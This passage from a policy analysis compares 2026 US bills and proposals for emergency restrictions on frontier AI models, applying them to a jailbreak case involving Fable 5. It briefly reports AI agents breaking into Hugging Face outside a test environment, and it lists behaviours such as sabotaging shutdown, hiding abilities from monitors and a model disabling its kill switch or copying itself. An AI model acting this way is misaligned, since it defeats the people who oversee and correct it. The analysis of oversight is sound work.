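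If Beijing used the licences in China's draft to stop companies from publishing their best weights, foreign users would have fewer alternatives to download, and an American control on weights would stay effective for longer. This would help an American control on hosted access less, because the draft lets Chinese companies keep serving foreign customers over the internet.

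## July to December 2026: proposals for published criteria and procedure

In June 2026, four House members asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and who would decide. Five weeks later, three of the four sponsored bills that would put procedures for such restrictions into law. Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin joined Lori Trahan and others on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

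The companies in the two June cases also wanted legislation. Anthropic called for a process set out in statute, and OpenAI called in September for mandatory national rules. Both would gain predictability and can afford compliance costs that a smaller rival might struggle to meet, so their support is weak evidence that such rules would benefit everyone else.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

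The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in BIS's deleted entry 4E091. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict such a model if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of the following:

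- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would have to describe the source of the risk, the criteria for lifting the restriction and any fix that would remove the risk.

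The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the developer would see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported it. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings, which would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. The Secretary could therefore restrict a model for up to 135 days with only one full finding.

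The Secretary could also restrict only certain users, uses or channels, or make the restriction depend on whether a particular safeguard was in place. In June, this would have let officials stop people from using Fable 5 to look for software vulnerabilities while still allowing them to use it for other work.

But a short shutdown could avoid almost all judicial review. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June controls lasted 18 days, under the 45-day limit. Congressional committees would get a copy of the provisional order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish any decision to lift the order early, but not the order itself. A judge could set aside a final order as arbitrary, which is not normally possible for decisions under ECRA.

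The bill also wouldn't guarantee published technical criteria. Officials would have to apply any testing methods the Secretary had published that were relevant to the risk before making a full finding. But the emergency-order section doesn't require the Secretary to publish any, so a Secretary who wanted more discretion would have a reason not to.

Section 8 would be the only way for any official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's stated reason was possible diversion to foreign military intelligence, so a future Secretary might argue that the clause did not cover a similar letter. Officials could make the same argument about a request like the one about GPT-5.6 if they called it a precaution against a less immediate danger. They would then have more freedom to act under other laws when the alleged danger was smaller.

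The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Officials would then have a regular source of technical information and depend less on calls like the one from Amazon's chief executive. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the bill with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

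### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act would give a different power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Director of CISA. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut their systems down. Rep. Lieu's office published a supporter's argument that no current law guarantees the largest developers can do this.

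The Secretary could order a shutdown or a milder measure only after a "covered incident", and the measure would have to be proportionate. Most kinds of covered incident involve misbehaviour by the AI system, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal nobody intended. Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage also counts.

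The company would get no notice before the order, and the bill sets no time limit or criteria for lifting it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would first have to wait for a second, final order.

Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* links the proposal to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so drafting had begun before the attack was public. The bill might not cover that attack, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Under the bill, red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, which OpenAI's agents had left, but the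 bill does not define "other structured testing".

Semafor also doubts that a switch would always work, because a capable model might disable it or copy itself elsewhere. This was not a problem with Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline within hours.

### Two less detailed proposals

Without new legislation, BIS could create the temporary 0Y521 entry that Mayer Brown's lawyers had suggested, with stated technical parameters for AI models. These entries normally expire after a year unless BIS extends them. The entry would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export, but Congress could do so by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

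The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict models, and that another administration might have acted as the current one did in June. It wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It wants these safeguards to apply whichever law officials use, even if a model's weights are public.

An override would be hard to use. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing legislation, which the President can veto. Overcoming a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which Congress would be very unlikely to manage within 18 days. The override might be more useful against a restriction that officials kept renewing.

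| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Temporary list entry | Center for American Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | BIS | Executive branch |
| What is the test? | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | An incident that has already happened | Published technical parameters | Not specified |
| What evidence? | Preliminary determination, then written findings | Determination that the incident occurred | Whether the model meets the parameters | Mandatory disclosure, details open |
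| What notice? | Chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close | None before the order | A published rule | Not specified |
| How long? | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No limit | Normally one year, with extensions | Temporary, length open |
| Who reviews it? | Commerce at a hearing, then courts after a final order | Homeland Security, then an appeals court | Courts, very narrowly | Courts, possibly Congress |

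### Fable 5 under the two bills

Suppose both bills had been law on 12 June, when officials had Amazon's report of a jailbreak and Anthropic denied that the jailbreak gave attackers anything new.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have needed at least a preliminary determination that Fable 5 presented an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Amazon's report alone would have been weak support, because it concerned catalogued flaws and flaws the researchers had planted. He would also have had to let Anthropic try to fix the bypass first, or explain in writing why he couldn't wait. If he had issued the order that day, Anthropic would have received criteria for getting the model back.

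The dispute over marginal capability would not have prevented a provisional order, because one can be issued without a technical assessment. It would have mattered at the hearing, where the bill's wording might have weakened Anthropic's case. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion would cover the catalogued flaws but not Anthropic's evidence that eight other models wrote the same exploit demonstration, because those are foundation models.

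Anthropic could have relied on a different clause, which counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available". If anyone can get the same help from a Chinese model, that help is arguably publicly available. A strict reading of this exclusion makes sense, because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to rivals' models. But a strict reading could let officials restrict a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have.

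If Anthropic had requested a hearing on the first day, Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide. A separate application to lift the order would have required an answer by 26 June. The actual controls ended on 30 June, so the formal process might not have been faster than negotiation. Its main benefit would have been that Anthropic knew what it had to prove.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act on 12 June. Fable 5 had not hidden anything from a monitor or resisted a shutdown, and nobody had reported any deaths or damage. The researchers had got past the safeguards, which is different from the model changing its own restrictions, and their work might well count as structured testing. The Act would have required Anthropic to have a way to switch Fable 5 off, but not to use it or to file an incident report.

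The first bill therefore allows officials to act before anyone is hurt, but requires them to make a difficult prediction. The second removes most of the need for prediction, but could leave officials waiting while a hostile intelligence service used the same jailbreak.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Before the June dispute, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules should apply to companies based on their spending, rather than to models based on how they are built. As an example, they suggested covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They thought such a threshold would need fewer updates than one based on models, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their products.

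They compare AI with drugs and banking, and think it is more like banking. A drug that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous because of what its maker does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Similarly, a company might have one model that is good at acting independently but knows little biology, and a weaker model that knows about biological threats. The two could be dangerous together even if each passed its own test.

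Fable 5 fits this argument well, because its safety depended on Anthropic's classifiers and monitoring as much as on the model. But spending is a poor guide to danger when a small company can distil a strong model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan also didn't specify what the rules should require, so their proposal determines which companies are covered but not when a release must stop. A spending threshold would not have resolved Ball's complaint, made a year later in his post for the Foundation for American Innovation, that the requirements for approval were unknown.

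The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Its rules apply only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold, and a developer's duties increase with its revenue and AI spending. The verification requirement applies only to companies that have had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

### The case against publishing criteria

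One objection is that published criteria help adversaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a rule describing dangerous algorithms in advance could reveal valuable secrets. That risk is a good reason to keep some technical details classified, but not to hide procedural rules such as a developer's right to a hearing.

Developers may also build models that fall just below a published threshold. That would be a success if the threshold measured danger well, because the models would be less dangerous, but it is a problem if the threshold measures only a proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also worry that if dangerous properties triggered regulation directly, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Requiring developers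 to let outsiders test their models would reduce that problem but not remove it.

The last objection is that thresholds become outdated quickly. One weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that officials could raise its compute threshold but never lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the bill will no longer cover some of them. The definition of catastrophic harm should last longer, since 50 deaths will be as serious in 2030 as in 2026, but it is much harder to apply before the harm occurs.

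### The case against any power to block releases

A more basic objection is that officials will misuse the power, however carefully Congress defines it. The Center for American Progress, which supports a limited power, imagines an administration secretly demanding changes to a model's political content before allowing its release, or favouring a company in which the President's family has invested. Time limits only partly prevent this. At the pace of releases that Neil Chilson counted, a 45-day order could last through three releases. A developer that faced such an order and had no judge to turn to might do as officials asked, even if it expected to win at the hearing.

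The power may also achieve little if comparable models are available abroad, while its costs to users and defenders begin immediately.

But without a specific power, officials can still use other laws, as the Commerce Department and the Pentagon both did against Anthropic. To stop officials from blocking models, Congress would also have to restrict how officials use those laws, and accept that they could then only ask a developer to withdraw a model, even if it was about to help someone attack a hospital. A narrow power with a high threshold seems better than either the June arrangement or no power at all, but courts should be able to review the first order, not just the second.

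### Where the bills stood in December

Neither bill had become law by early December. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Much of the later debate concerned whether the Act should override state laws. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revision that would let states keep stronger protections, but had not released the full text ten days later, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. It is therefore unclear whether the emergency-order section will change.

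Senator Mark Warner's rival bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would set up testing before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lawyers at Crowell & Moring see bipartisan interest in frontier-model rules but think divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). President Trump could veto a bill that limited his powers. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override him.
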